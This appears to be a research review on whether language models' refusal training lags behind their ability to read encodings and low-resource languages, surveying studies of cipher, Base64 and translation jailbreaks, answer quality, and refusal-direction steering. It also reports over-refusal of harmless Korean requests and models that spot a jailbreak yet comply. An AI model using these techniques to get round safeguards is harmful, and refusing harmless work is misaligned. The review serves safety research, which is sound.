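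The same experiment included 100 harmful instructions per cipher, which the models had to decrypt but not carry out. On a measure of overlap with the original wording, Claude's score fell from 1.00 on harmless text to 0.65 on harmful instructions in Caesar, and from 0.98 to 0.64 in Morse. In Atbash, it fell only from 0.98 to 0.89. Claude probably declined about a third of the harmful texts in the two well-known codes and far fewer in the obscure one, although it could read all three. Its refusals seem to have carried over to Atbash less well than its ability to decrypt. However, the harmful and harmless texts differed in length and subject, and GPT-4o's scores in Caesar and Morse barely changed. Maskey and colleagues also consider refusing to decrypt overcautious, since decrypting a question does not answer it.

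### Refusing after decoding

A model might not need separate refusal training for every encoding if it first restates the request in plain English, as GPT-4o did in the defense against multi-image attacks. GPT-4 sometimes did this unprompted in 2023. Wei and colleagues printed one refusal in which the model wrote out the decoded question about money laundering and then declined to help.

Reasoning models can do the same before they begin the answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which introduces a method for training models to reason about written safety rules, includes an example in which o1 decodes a ROT13 request letter by letter, writes that the user seems to be trying to get around its policy, and refuses. OpenAI chose this single example for an announcement, so it provides no refusal rate. The request also follows the format of the 2023 ROT13 test, and Wei and colleagues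 had shown OpenAI their preliminary results, so OpenAI may have trained o1 on that format.

*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested the idea more systematically on ten open models, using Leetspeak (English with digits in place of some letters) and Arabic and Hindi written in Latin letters. The models refused 98% of harmful requests in ordinary English and 48% in Leetspeak. Nearly all the other Leetspeak replies were off topic, and only 0.4% answered the request.

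The models could read at least some of the text. Bin Safi asked them to pick the meaning of a rewritten request from four similar options, without having to reply to it. Qwen3-4B chose correctly 78.5% of the time for Arabic in Latin letters, yet refused only 5% of the harmful requests in that form, compared with 94% in Arabic script. So the chance that a model understands a request, C, can be much lower when the model simply replies than when it is asked what the same request means. A researcher who measures decoding in a separate test, as Handa and colleagues did, may get the higher value and wrongly assume that the model understood requests it answered off-topic.

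Telling the models to decode each request before answering raised refusals in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script, without any retraining. Refusals rose more where the models decoded better. These results support the explanation for o1's refusal, though none of the ten models has more than 27 billion parameters and the scripts didn't include Base64.

### Encoded requests in 2026

Small open models still mostly fail to read Base64. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) sent 300 harmful requests to each of five models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. The models gave harmful replies to 22.9% of the requests in plain text, but to only 0.13% (2 of 1,500) in Base64. In Base64, 65.6% of the replies showed that the model had misunderstood the request. Mistral 7B complied with 91% of the plain requests but misunderstood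 97% of the encoded ones. It often said it had decoded the message and then responded to something else, in one case with a recipe for tomato sauce.

Maddula scored almost all of the remaining third of the Base64 replies as safe, but short refusals counted as safe whether or not the model had read the request. One of the five models was Llama-3.1-8B, and Handa and colleagues had found that it decoded no Base64. Zhang and colleagues found that none of their four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, could read Base64. Many of these refusals may therefore have had nothing to do with the content of the requests.

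Somewhat larger open models fall in between. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters received harmful requests in Base64, about a fifth of their replies passed a low threshold for harmfulness. None of the models in that experiment could decode ROT13, two years after GPT-4o did so almost perfectly. Different models therefore become able to read the same encoding at different times, and a developer of small models may face in 2026 a problem that OpenAI faced in 2023.

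Leading models now routinely read ROT13. In April 2026, Sweigart sent several chatbots a harmless ROT13 message that asked them to call its writer Christopher (*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*). GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and a DeepSeek model all did. Anthropic's safety filter paused the chat before Claude Opus 4.6 could answer.

Such filters are separate programs that check what goes into and comes out of a model, so a blocked chat isn't evidence of what the model itself has learned to refuse. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* says that model's filters look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It advises users to avoid Base64 and other cipher-like text, which can trigger the filters by accident. A developer can make a filter cover an encoding as soon as it becomes a concern, but the filter can then also block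 programmers who paste encoded data for ordinary reasons.

Llama-3.1-8B's blanket refusal of text in look-alike letters came largely from the instructions around the text. When Zhang and colleagues put the same kind of instructions around harmless, unencoded requests, the model's refusal rate rose from 10% to 83%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate hardly changed, from 11% to 12%. Wei and colleagues had used their unicorn question to avoid mistaking this kind of refusal for safety, but Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers on attacks that transform the input and found no later one with such a control.

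Learning to refuse requests in known encodings also doesn't protect a model against requests in unfamiliar ones. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 produced gibberish when asked to communicate in an unfamiliar cipher. Gemini 3 and models in the GPT-5 series could use the cipher, and their safety training could fail when they did. The ciphers were arbitrary rearrangements of the alphabet, so the newest models can use encodings beyond those that Maskey and colleagues found in pretraining data, and developers can no longer list in advance every encoding a model will be able to read.

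## How much harm can a model do with a half-learned skill?

Most counts of unsafe answers to encoded requests don't separate correct answers from useless ones. A model that can barely decode a request may comply but give an attacker nothing useful. In Maddula's experiment, Mistral 7B received a request with digits in place of some letters. It misread the altered form of "step-by-step" as the size of an image, 573 by 573 pixels, and treated the request as one to download that image. The five models in the experiment gave 343 harmful answers to plain requests. When digits replaced letters, only 26 of the same requests got harmful answers, while the models misunderstood 242 and handled 67 safely.

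The unsafe-response rate U depends on how often the model understands a request and how often it refuses. Harm also depends on the quality of the answer. Let Q be the share of its usual accuracy that the model keeps when it understands a request in an unusual form and complies.

### Compliant but empty answers

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built answer quality into a score for jailbreaks, which are ways of presenting a request that get around refusal training. An automated grader decides whether the model refused and rates the answer from 0 to 1 for how specific and how convincing it is:

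score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

An incoherent answer can therefore score zero, just like a refusal. A grader that only searched for refusal phrases scored answers an average of 0.48 higher than human raters did on the same scale. Some published successes also looked smaller when Souly and colleagues read the full answers. For example, GPT-4's answers in Scots Gaelic were mostly vague or incoherent.

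Poor answers might come from a model's reluctance or from the distortion itself, so the researchers ran two tests designed to rule out reluctance. One used Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and the other gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in ordinary models tended to produce worse answers.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more exactly. It is hard to grade instructions for a weapon, so they made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then applied eight jailbreaks. The tax is

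(normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

with accuracy under the jailbreak computed only over the questions that the model answered. A fall from 90% to 45% would be a tax of 50%. Some jailbreaks cost almost nothing, while others cost up to 92% on mathematics.

Nikolić and colleagues also found that the tax was about the same for the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. If that were generally true, distorted input would protect against misuse even as models improved.

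### The loss shrinks in stronger models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found the opposite in models made by Anthropic, where they work. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five biology and science benchmarks. Nineteen encode the text, and the other nine use methods such as role-play or misleading instructions. For each combination, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, and they did the same for the undistorted questions.

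The table shows accuracy on two of the five benchmarks. WMDP Bio mostly tests recall of biology, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions. The last column is the average relative loss over all five.

| Model | WMDP Bio: plain | WMDP Bio: distorted | GPQA: plain | GPQA: distorted | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% | 55.1% | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 85.5% | 73.8% | 70.2% | 51.4% | 24.3% |
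| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 77.8% | 74.2% | 56.6% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 82.4% | 83.3% | 68.5% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 88.7% | 83.5% | 85.9% | 70.9% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 89.9% | 87.8% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 7.7% |

With maximum thinking, Opus 4.6 answered distorted GPQA questions better than Opus 4.5 answered plain ones. Its average loss of accuracy across five benchmarks was 7.7%, and nearly two thirds of that came from one benchmark about DNA cloning, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The questions in that benchmark are long, and the median jailbreak added almost 16,000 tokens to them. On the other four benchmarks, the average loss was about 3.5%.

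Much of the improvement seems to come from better decoding. Zhu and colleagues checked GPQA transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and found a correlation of 0.79 between decoding a question and answering it correctly. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The loss from encodings shrank gradually from model to model, whereas the loss from the other jailbreaks mostly disappeared between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4. Some of Haiku's 33.1% therefore does not come from half-learned encodings.

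Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the text also tended to reduce accuracy more (a rank correlation of 0.69). After accounting for length, the study found no detectable effect of how unusual the text was. Rare ciphers may therefore be hard for models partly because they turn a short question into a very long one.

Nikolić and colleagues may have seen no benefit from a larger model because they tested different jailbreaks as well as different models. In the most damaging jailbreaks they tested, a second language model rewrites the prompt, and if it drops or muddles part of the question, even a very capable model can't recover what was lost. The jailbreaks in the newer experiment follow fixed templates, and a capable enough model can usually undo the encoding. Choosing the best of ten ways of asking may also have helped the stronger models more. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking most often did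 best when told to decode the question before answering, while Haiku 4.5 most often did best when asked for the answer directly. In Bin Safi's experiment, the same instruction to decode first increased refusals of harmful requests, so being better at reading encoded prompts does not only help attackers.

All the models in the newer experiment are Claude models, and results from other families are less consistent. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested much milder distortions. In the worst case, typos and odd spacing lowered accuracy by an average of about 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5 and 9.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, which may have lowered its score. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) reports that rewording questions into logically equivalent but more convoluted forms reduced performance by roughly 20 to 30% for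 reasoning models and 45 to 50% for general-purpose models. A model can evidently lose accuracy on text that it reads without trouble, and thinking before answering seems to help.

### How far the percentages can be trusted

The percentages probably understate how badly the weaker models did. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. Haiku 4.5 fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, losing 39% of its score but 64% of its advantage over guessing. For Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the same correction raises the loss only from 5.5% to about 8%.

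In five of the ten ways of asking, the prompt also gave the answer options in plain English after the model had worked on the distorted question. A model that had understood little could still pick the option that sounded most plausible. A request for a harmful procedure doesn't include a list of possible answers, and a model that misreads the request may answer a different question.

A more basic limit is that these benchmarks test accuracy, not refusal. A model should answer all of the questions, so we can't tell from the 7.7% loss how many harmful requests Opus 4.6 would refuse in the same encodings. Zhu and colleagues also assume that the loss on these questions carries over to harmful ones.

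### Recall recovers before reasoning

Distortion hurt performance more on questions that require reasoning. The average relative loss across all models was 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA. Zhu and colleagues measured how much reasoning each benchmark requires by comparing accuracy on undistorted questions when models did and did not reason before answering. Reasoning added about 1 point on WMDP Bio and 25 on GPQA, with the other three benchmarks in between.

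For Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus models, performance generally fell more on benchmarks that needed more reasoning. Haiku 4.5 showed no clear pattern and lost 30 to 40% on every benchmark, as expected of a model that often fails before it has a question to reason about. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because five benchmarks are very few for a correlation, and they also differ in subject and length.

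If this holds, a model learning to read an encoding will be able to repeat facts through it before it can solve hard problems that way. Many harmful requests require only recall, so early in a lag window, the model's weak grasp of the encoding would protect against them less than its effect on difficult science questions suggests.

### What answer quality does to the hump

Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, found that unsafe answers were most frequent when inputs were of intermediate difficulty. Harder inputs led to more garbled answers, and easier ones to more refusals. This is the hump in U, with input difficulty in place of model progress.

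The difficult side of the hump is better evidence about training than the easy side, though. As a model learns to read an encoding, its answers should go from garbled to coherent. But a model may refuse requests in an easy encoding because they still resemble ordinary text, and a difficult encoding doesn't come to resemble ordinary text when a model masters it. U might stay high unless refusal training extends to that encoding.

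Answer quality makes the rising side steeper. In the invented series from the first section, U was 0.04, 0.36 and 0.05 for the early, middle and late versions. Suppose that Q is 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. The chance of a harmful answer that is also accurate is then roughly 0.02, 0.29 and 0.05. The middle version was nine times as likely as the early one to give an unsafe answer, and is about fourteen times as likely to give a useful one. (The benchmark losses cannot be plugged in for Q, because they include questions that the model failed to understand, which C already covers.)

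A weak skill therefore limits harm, but only for a while. As a model learns to read an encoding, it understands more requests and answers them more accurately, so C and Q tend to rise together. Once both are high, only refusal and any outside safeguards limit harm. Zhu and colleagues accordingly recommend that developers not count on a loss of capability in their safety cases, the arguments they make that a model is safe enough to release. A weak skill also limits only the harm that takes competence. A robot that sees poorly, for example, can hurt someone because it fails to notice a hazard.

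### Long tasks

The limit may last longer for tasks with many steps. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to an agent running a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without refusing. The agent could call tools and hand parts of a task to copies of itself. It scored 58.6% on undistorted tasks and lost an average of 40% of that score under nine jailbreaks, compared with losses of 8 to 15% on the question-and-answer benchmarks.

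The average covers losses ranging from 1.7% with ROT13 to 75.6% with a jailbreak that involved no cipher. The test was also harder than just reading encoded text. When only its instructions were encoded, the agent decoded them once and did everything else in plain English. The researchers then told it to keep working in the encoding, which it did only part of the time. Much of the 40% loss may thus come from having to think and write in an encoding. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models can translate a cipher accurately and still reason poorly in it.

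Simple arithmetic shows why small losses matter more in long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake. It completes t steps with probability p to the power t, so the longest task that it can complete with probability s has about

ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 95%, the figure is only about 14. A distortion that costs 4 points on a single question could therefore cut the length of a manageable task by four fifths.

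Real models can be more or less reliable than these assumptions imply. They can notice and fix errors, but Sinha and colleagues also found that models without a thinking stage made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in their context. Larger models were no better, but recent thinking models did not have this problem.

By the same arithmetic, the protection could disappear quickly. If a better model recovers those 4 points per step, the manageable length goes from 14 steps back to 69, although the gain on a short benchmark would look minor. More capable agents seem to withstand disturbances better, but not reliably. *AgentPerturb* (2026) disturbed the interactions of ten agents in controlled ways, without encoding their instructions. The three most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, lost less than half as much as the others on average, but the overall trend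 was weak and not statistically significant. Two DeepSeek models with almost the same general capability differed more than tenfold in how much they lost on one benchmark, so developers have to test a particular agent to learn how much a distortion hampers it.

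## Has the safety gap in low-resource languages closed?

Low-resource languages have an advantage over encodings as a test for a lag, because people write to chatbots in languages like Swahili and Khmer, and models learn these languages gradually from whatever text pretraining includes. In 2023, translating a harmful request into a language with little text on the web was one of the easiest ways to get GPT-4 to answer it. By 2026, most leading models were about as safe in the low-resource languages that researchers usually test as in English. Small open models were still less safe in those languages, though much of what they write in them is too incoherent to do harm.

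### GPT-4 in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back. They sorted the replies by hand into unsafe answers, refusals and unclear replies, as Wei and colleagues had done for encodings. The table orders the languages by the share of unclear replies, which roughly indicates how poorly GPT-4 handled each language. It omits Ukrainian, Hebrew, Mandarin and Arabic, where at most 3% of replies were unclear and at most 7% were unsafe.

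| Language | Unclear | Unsafe | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Italian | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Hindi | 2% | 7% | 92% |
| Thai | 4% | 10% | 86% |
| Bengali | 6% | 13% | 81% |
| Scots Gaelic | 12% | 43% | 45% |
| Zulu | 30% | 53% | 17% |
| Guarani | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Hmong | 67% | 29% | 5% |

GPT-4's unsafe-response rate rose and then fell as its ability in a language increased, peaking in languages it could use fairly well but not fluently. A safety lag predicts the same pattern across model versions. However, the evidence for the fall comes from only two languages, and Souly and colleagues later found that GPT-4's answers in Scots Gaelic were mostly vague or incoherent. The rate of useful harmful answers probably peaked at a lower level than the table suggests.

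The best-known figure from Yong and colleagues is 79%, the share of requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of the four rarest languages. That is the right measure for an attacker who can try all four, but the success rate in any single language was no higher than 53%.

The same version of GPT-4 gave an unsafe answer to only one of the 520 requests in Base64. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may already have dealt with that attack. If so, OpenAI addressed a well-publicized encoding before it addressed Zulu, a language with millions of speakers. The researchers attribute the failures in low-resource languages to mismatched generalization, but they could not check this because OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-4 learned these languages or which languages its safety training covered.

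A few days later, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced MultiJail, the benchmark that most later work uses, in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. It contains 315 harmful English requests, which native speakers translated into nine other languages. The paper distinguishes users who happen to write in another language from attackers who combine translation with a jailbreak instruction. Under such attacks, ChatGPT gave unsafe output 81% of the time and GPT-4 41% of the time, though these rates reflect the instruction as well as the language.

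### MultiJail three years later

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 newer models and collected 81,900 responses. They found that 24.5% of responses were unsafe in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), compared with 22.2% in the high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). The total works out to two responses per prompt from each model, and the prompt for one of the two may have included MultiJail's added jailbreak instruction, which would help explain why the rates are so high even in English.

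Three models account for the 2.3-point difference. Llama 3.1-8B was 17.4 points less safe in the low-resource languages, EXAONE 3.5-7.8B was 9.4 points less safe, and Mistral Large 3 was 8.8 points less safe. The other ten models had an average gap of about −0.2 points, so they were very slightly safer in the low-resource languages. Size doesn't fully explain which models had large gaps, since Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, while Gemma-2-9B has about 9 billion and had a gap of only 0.7 points.

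Some of the paper's summary statements are stronger than its data. It says that all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have gaps within one point of zero, but it lists a gap of +2.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. It also reports that the overall difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.24). With roughly 57,000 responses in the two groups, a 2.3-point difference would be highly significant in an ordinary test, so the reported value seems to rest on far fewer data points. Calling the remaining gap small is safer than saying there is none.

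A larger study had similar results. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail on 61 configurations, each a model at one setting of randomness, from five model families, with ten responses to every prompt. English was less safe than the low-resource languages in 22 configurations, but these represent only a handful of models. They are all 16 configurations of Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five Claude configurations.

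Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand Bengali doesn't explain the difference, because another model found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's safe responses. The more likely explanation is that Grok is bad at refusing in English. A model can therefore be as safe in low-resource languages as in English, or safer, without having good safety training in any language. The GPT models often still did worst in Swahili or Javanese, though their overall unsafe-response rates were only 4 to 7%.

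Zhang, Patel and colleagues also tried to separate the reasons for a failure, using a method from exam scoring. In their model, the chance of a safe response depends on

(model's safety + its adjustment for this language) − (difficulty of the request + difficulty of the language + extra difficulty of this request in this language)

The last term identifies requests that are unexpectedly hard to refuse in one language. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the term's variation, although native speakers traced some of the worst outliers to mistranslations in MultiJail. Requests about physical harm, such as theft and weapons, were overrepresented among the hard ones.

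They also found that models were more likely to switch between refusing and answering when given the same request again in a low-resource language. This inconsistency helps attackers who retry, even if the average rate of unsafe answers is the same. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 5% of the time in two languages. In the first, it always answers the same 5% of requests. In the second, it has a 5% chance of answering any request each time it is asked. An attacker who tries each request ten times will succeed with 5% of them in the first language, but with about 40% in the second.

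### Old benchmarks

MultiJail and its translations have been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on them, either deliberately or because copies ended up in web data. A model could then refuse these 315 requests in these ten languages without having learned to refuse others. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second benchmark, XSafety, where 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. The pattern is therefore less likely to be a quirk of MultiJail, but XSafety has also been public for years, so developers may have trained on it too.

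Contamination can also make a gap look too large. For *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) translated 100 requests from two popular English benchmarks into Somali. Dahir notes that models may have seen the English versions in training but almost certainly not the new Somali ones. A model that had memorized the English requests would refuse them in English, making its Somali results look worse than they should. Avoiding this problem requires requests that are new in both languages. The same problem could affect any study that newly translates AdvBench, including Yong and colleagues' study, although AdvBench was only a few months old when they used it.

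### Safer in Korean than in English

The main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* used 1,235 harmful requests about weapons, political violence, crime and leaked military information. Experts wrote 496 of them for the study and took the rest from an earlier benchmark. Many of the requests used a jailbreak, such as a role-play. The requests were professionally translated into Korean. Three models used a checklist of harmful details to score each answer for harm from 0 to 100. On requests that did not refer to a particular country, 12 of the 14 models tested had lower harm scores in Korean than in English. The average difference was 10 points.

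Much of this difference came from the jailbreaks. Their writers had refined them in English against American models, and a jailbreak that depends on exact wording may not work after translation. Lee and colleagues therefore reduced every request to one or two plain sentences and tested the models again. The average difference shrank to 0.9 points. Five closed-weight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while five open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4, complied 6.0 points more often. The open-weight models had the usual language gap, which the first test hid because the translated jailbreaks worked poorly.

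The closed models' caution in Korean is only partly a success, because refusals of harmless requests also rose, in some cases to about double the English rate. These extra refusals don't fully explain the caution, since most models also gave less harmful detail in Korean when they did answer. But they mean Korean users get less help than they should.

Korean also has far more text on the web than Swahili or Khmer. The result shows that a language gap can reverse, but it is weak evidence about languages that models have barely learned.

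### Rarer languages and smaller models

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that the gap is still wide. They tested three open models in 23 languages, which they grouped by share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with more than 1% of the archive, 78.9% in those with 0.1 to 1%, and 43.9% in those with less than 0.1%. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 85.6% in the top group to 28.8% in the bottom one, Llama-3.1-8B's from 83.5% to 32.5%, and Gemma-2-9B's from 94.5% to 70.3%.

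The two studies can both be right, because their low-resource languages hardly overlap. The bottom group here is Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Only Swahili is also in MultiJail, and it is the language of the six in which Gemma's refusal rate was highest, at 86.2%. Both studies tested Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma's gap was 0.7 points in the MultiJail languages and 24 points in this wider set, while Llama's was 17 points and 51 points. These numbers are not strictly comparable because the requests and measures differ, but a model that shows almost no gap in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese can evidently do much worse in Burmese.

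Neither study can separate the effect of a rare language from that of a small model, because one tested leading models in familiar languages and the other tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in rarer ones. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by testing large and small models in the same ten African languages, including Amharic, Yoruba, Swahili and Zulu. Its prompts are based on new scenarios, so memorized benchmarks are unlikely to explain the results. The scenarios are set in particular African countries, and native speakers checked them for realism. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the responses, and the table gives some of its scores, out of 100, for safety and writing quality. The safety score is not a refusal rate, because the prompts included harmless requests.

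| Model | Safety: African languages | Safety: English | Writing: African languages | Writing: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.6 | 70.0 | 39.7 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

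GPT-5.6 Luna has almost no safety gap, even in languages where the small models in the other study failed badly. For Qwen3.5 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, the gap is more than 40 points. One reason for caution about the Luna result is that the grader comes from the same company as the model, although the researchers also had people check a sample of the grades.

The gap has closed, or nearly closed, in most of the leading models that researchers have tested, but it remains in small models, including some released in 2026. It is less clear whether leading models still have a gap in rarer languages. The ten African languages are rare by the standards of MultiJail, but most have millions of speakers, and there is little good evidence on how leading models behave in languages with almost no text online. The result for chat also may not extend to models that can take actions. In the web-browsing test by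 Nawal and colleagues, four closed-weight models were far less safe in lower-resource languages than in English.

AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, a Qwen3.5 model that researchers adapted to African languages, allows a small test of whether safety lags behind new language skills. It is better at these languages than the ordinary version of the same size, so if safety lagged, it should be less safe in them. Instead, its safety score in the African languages is almost 15 points higher than the ordinary version's. However, the grader may just be rewarding replies that make sense, and the adapted model's safety score in English is 8 points lower.

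### Incoherent replies

Most of these studies would not count gibberish as a refusal, which widens the measured safety gap even if nobody could use the reply. Dahir's Somali experiment shows how large this effect can be. Dahir tested the same three models as Aziz and colleagues, plus Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model whose 23 officially supported languages do not include Somali. A Claude model classified each reply as a refusal, compliance or unclear, and Dahir, a native Somali speaker, checked a sample. Dahir also sent each model 50 harmless requests in Somali and counted the helpful answers.

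| Model | English: refused | Somali: refused | Somali: complied | Somali: unclear | Harmless Somali: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 2% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 32% |

Llama has the largest safety gap, at 93 points, but its compliance rose only from 0% to 12%. Aya has a gap of 78 points but complied less often in Somali than in English, where it answered 17% of harmful requests. With unclear replies excluded, Qwen refused 86% of the time in Somali, not much below its 96% in English.

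The ranking changes again if the models are compared by how much harm their replies could do. Dahir reread the 30 Somali replies marked as compliance and found coherent passages of Somali in nine, all from Gemma, which had the smallest safety gap of the four models. Gemma refused most often because it was best at interpreting Somali, but it also gave the most usable answers when it failed to refuse. Some of the other 21 replies contained computer code, which might be useful to an attacker even if the Somali around it was not.

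The 43.9% refusal rate in the 23-language study should be interpreted with the same care. The study's grader had only two labels, refusal and non-refusal, and the Somali results for the same three models suggest that many of the non-refusals were useless.

Azime and colleagues often saw the opposite problem in African languages, where a broken or incomplete reply can be mistaken for a safe one. They call this incidental non-assistance. A separate category for unclear replies, like the one Dahir uses, avoids both mistakes.

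*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. These results are weak evidence of a gap in a leading company's model, because the test detected refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "I can't". It would have counted a polite refusal in Igala as compliance unless the reply was under 20 words long. The test also used only 14 requests per language. The English requests asked for harmful help directly, while the others used framings such as folklore or historical drama, so the style of the request changed along with its language.

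### Recognizing harm and acting on it

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized it and answered anyway. The reply looks the same either way, so Aziz and colleagues examined the models' internals.

As a model reads a request, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of many harmful and harmless requests and averaged each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives a harmfulness direction:

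v = (mean for harmful requests − mean for harmless requests) / length of that difference

Dividing by the length leaves only the direction in which the two groups differ. To score a new request, they multiplied each of its activations by the matching entry of v and added the results. A higher score means the request looks more like the harmful group. They computed v from only ten high-resource languages, so it contained no information from Khmer or Yoruba.

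The method comes from 2024 work by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They called the result a refusal direction because removing it from a model's activations suppressed refusals, while adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues confirmed the first effect in the models they tested. When they removed v at a middle layer, refusal of harmful requests in the high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama. So refusal in these models depends on their activations along this direction, which does not merely correlate with harmful requests.

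The same direction was then tested in languages that were not used to compute it. The test measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, including some in which a model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests. In those languages, the model had information that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but still failed to refuse most of the harmful ones.

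However, harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages, which could cause the failures. Suppose that in English harmful requests score about 8 and harmless ones about 2, and that the model refuses anything above 5. If harmful requests in Khmer score about 4 and harmless ones about −1, every harmful request still scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1. But no request scores above 5, so the model refuses nothing.

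Other evidence suggests that models can recognize a request as harmful and still comply. Lee and colleagues examined cases in which a model had refused one version of a request but complied with another. In about a third of these cases, the model identified the jailbreak in its visible reasoning but complied anyway. In the African-language study, a 9-billion-parameter model adapted to those languages scored 90.6% at classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. When it had to reply to the prompts, its safety score was only 55.1.

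"Recognition" may still be too strong a word for what the direction captures, because the harmful and harmless requests differed in topic as well as in harmfulness. The harmful ones came from collections such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. A model could tell them apart by detecting a word for "bomb". A stricter test would pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, as *ROK-FORTRESS* does.

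The models also knew these languages very poorly, scoring between 23% and 35% on four-option exam questions in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, where guessing would give 25%. Yet they could often tell which requests in these languages were harmful. This counts against the simplest version of the lag idea, in which a model learns to help in a language before it learns what is harmful there. Models seem to develop some sense of harmfulness early and learn only later to refuse because of it.

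### What adding the direction repairs

If low scores cause the failures, raising them should restore refusal. Aziz and colleagues added multiples of v to the activations, and refusals rose in the low-resource languages, which needed larger multiples than the high-resource ones. Adding v for every request would also make a model refuse harmless ones, so they built a small classifier that uses the activations to label each request harmful or harmless. The method adds v when the label is harmful and removes it otherwise, without changing the model's parameters. They trained the classifier on data from the high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.

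The table gives average refusal rates over the six low-resource languages, before and after this treatment.

| Model | Harmful: before | Harmful: after | Harmless: before | Harmless: after | Harmful, high-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 91% | 10% | 11% | 95% |
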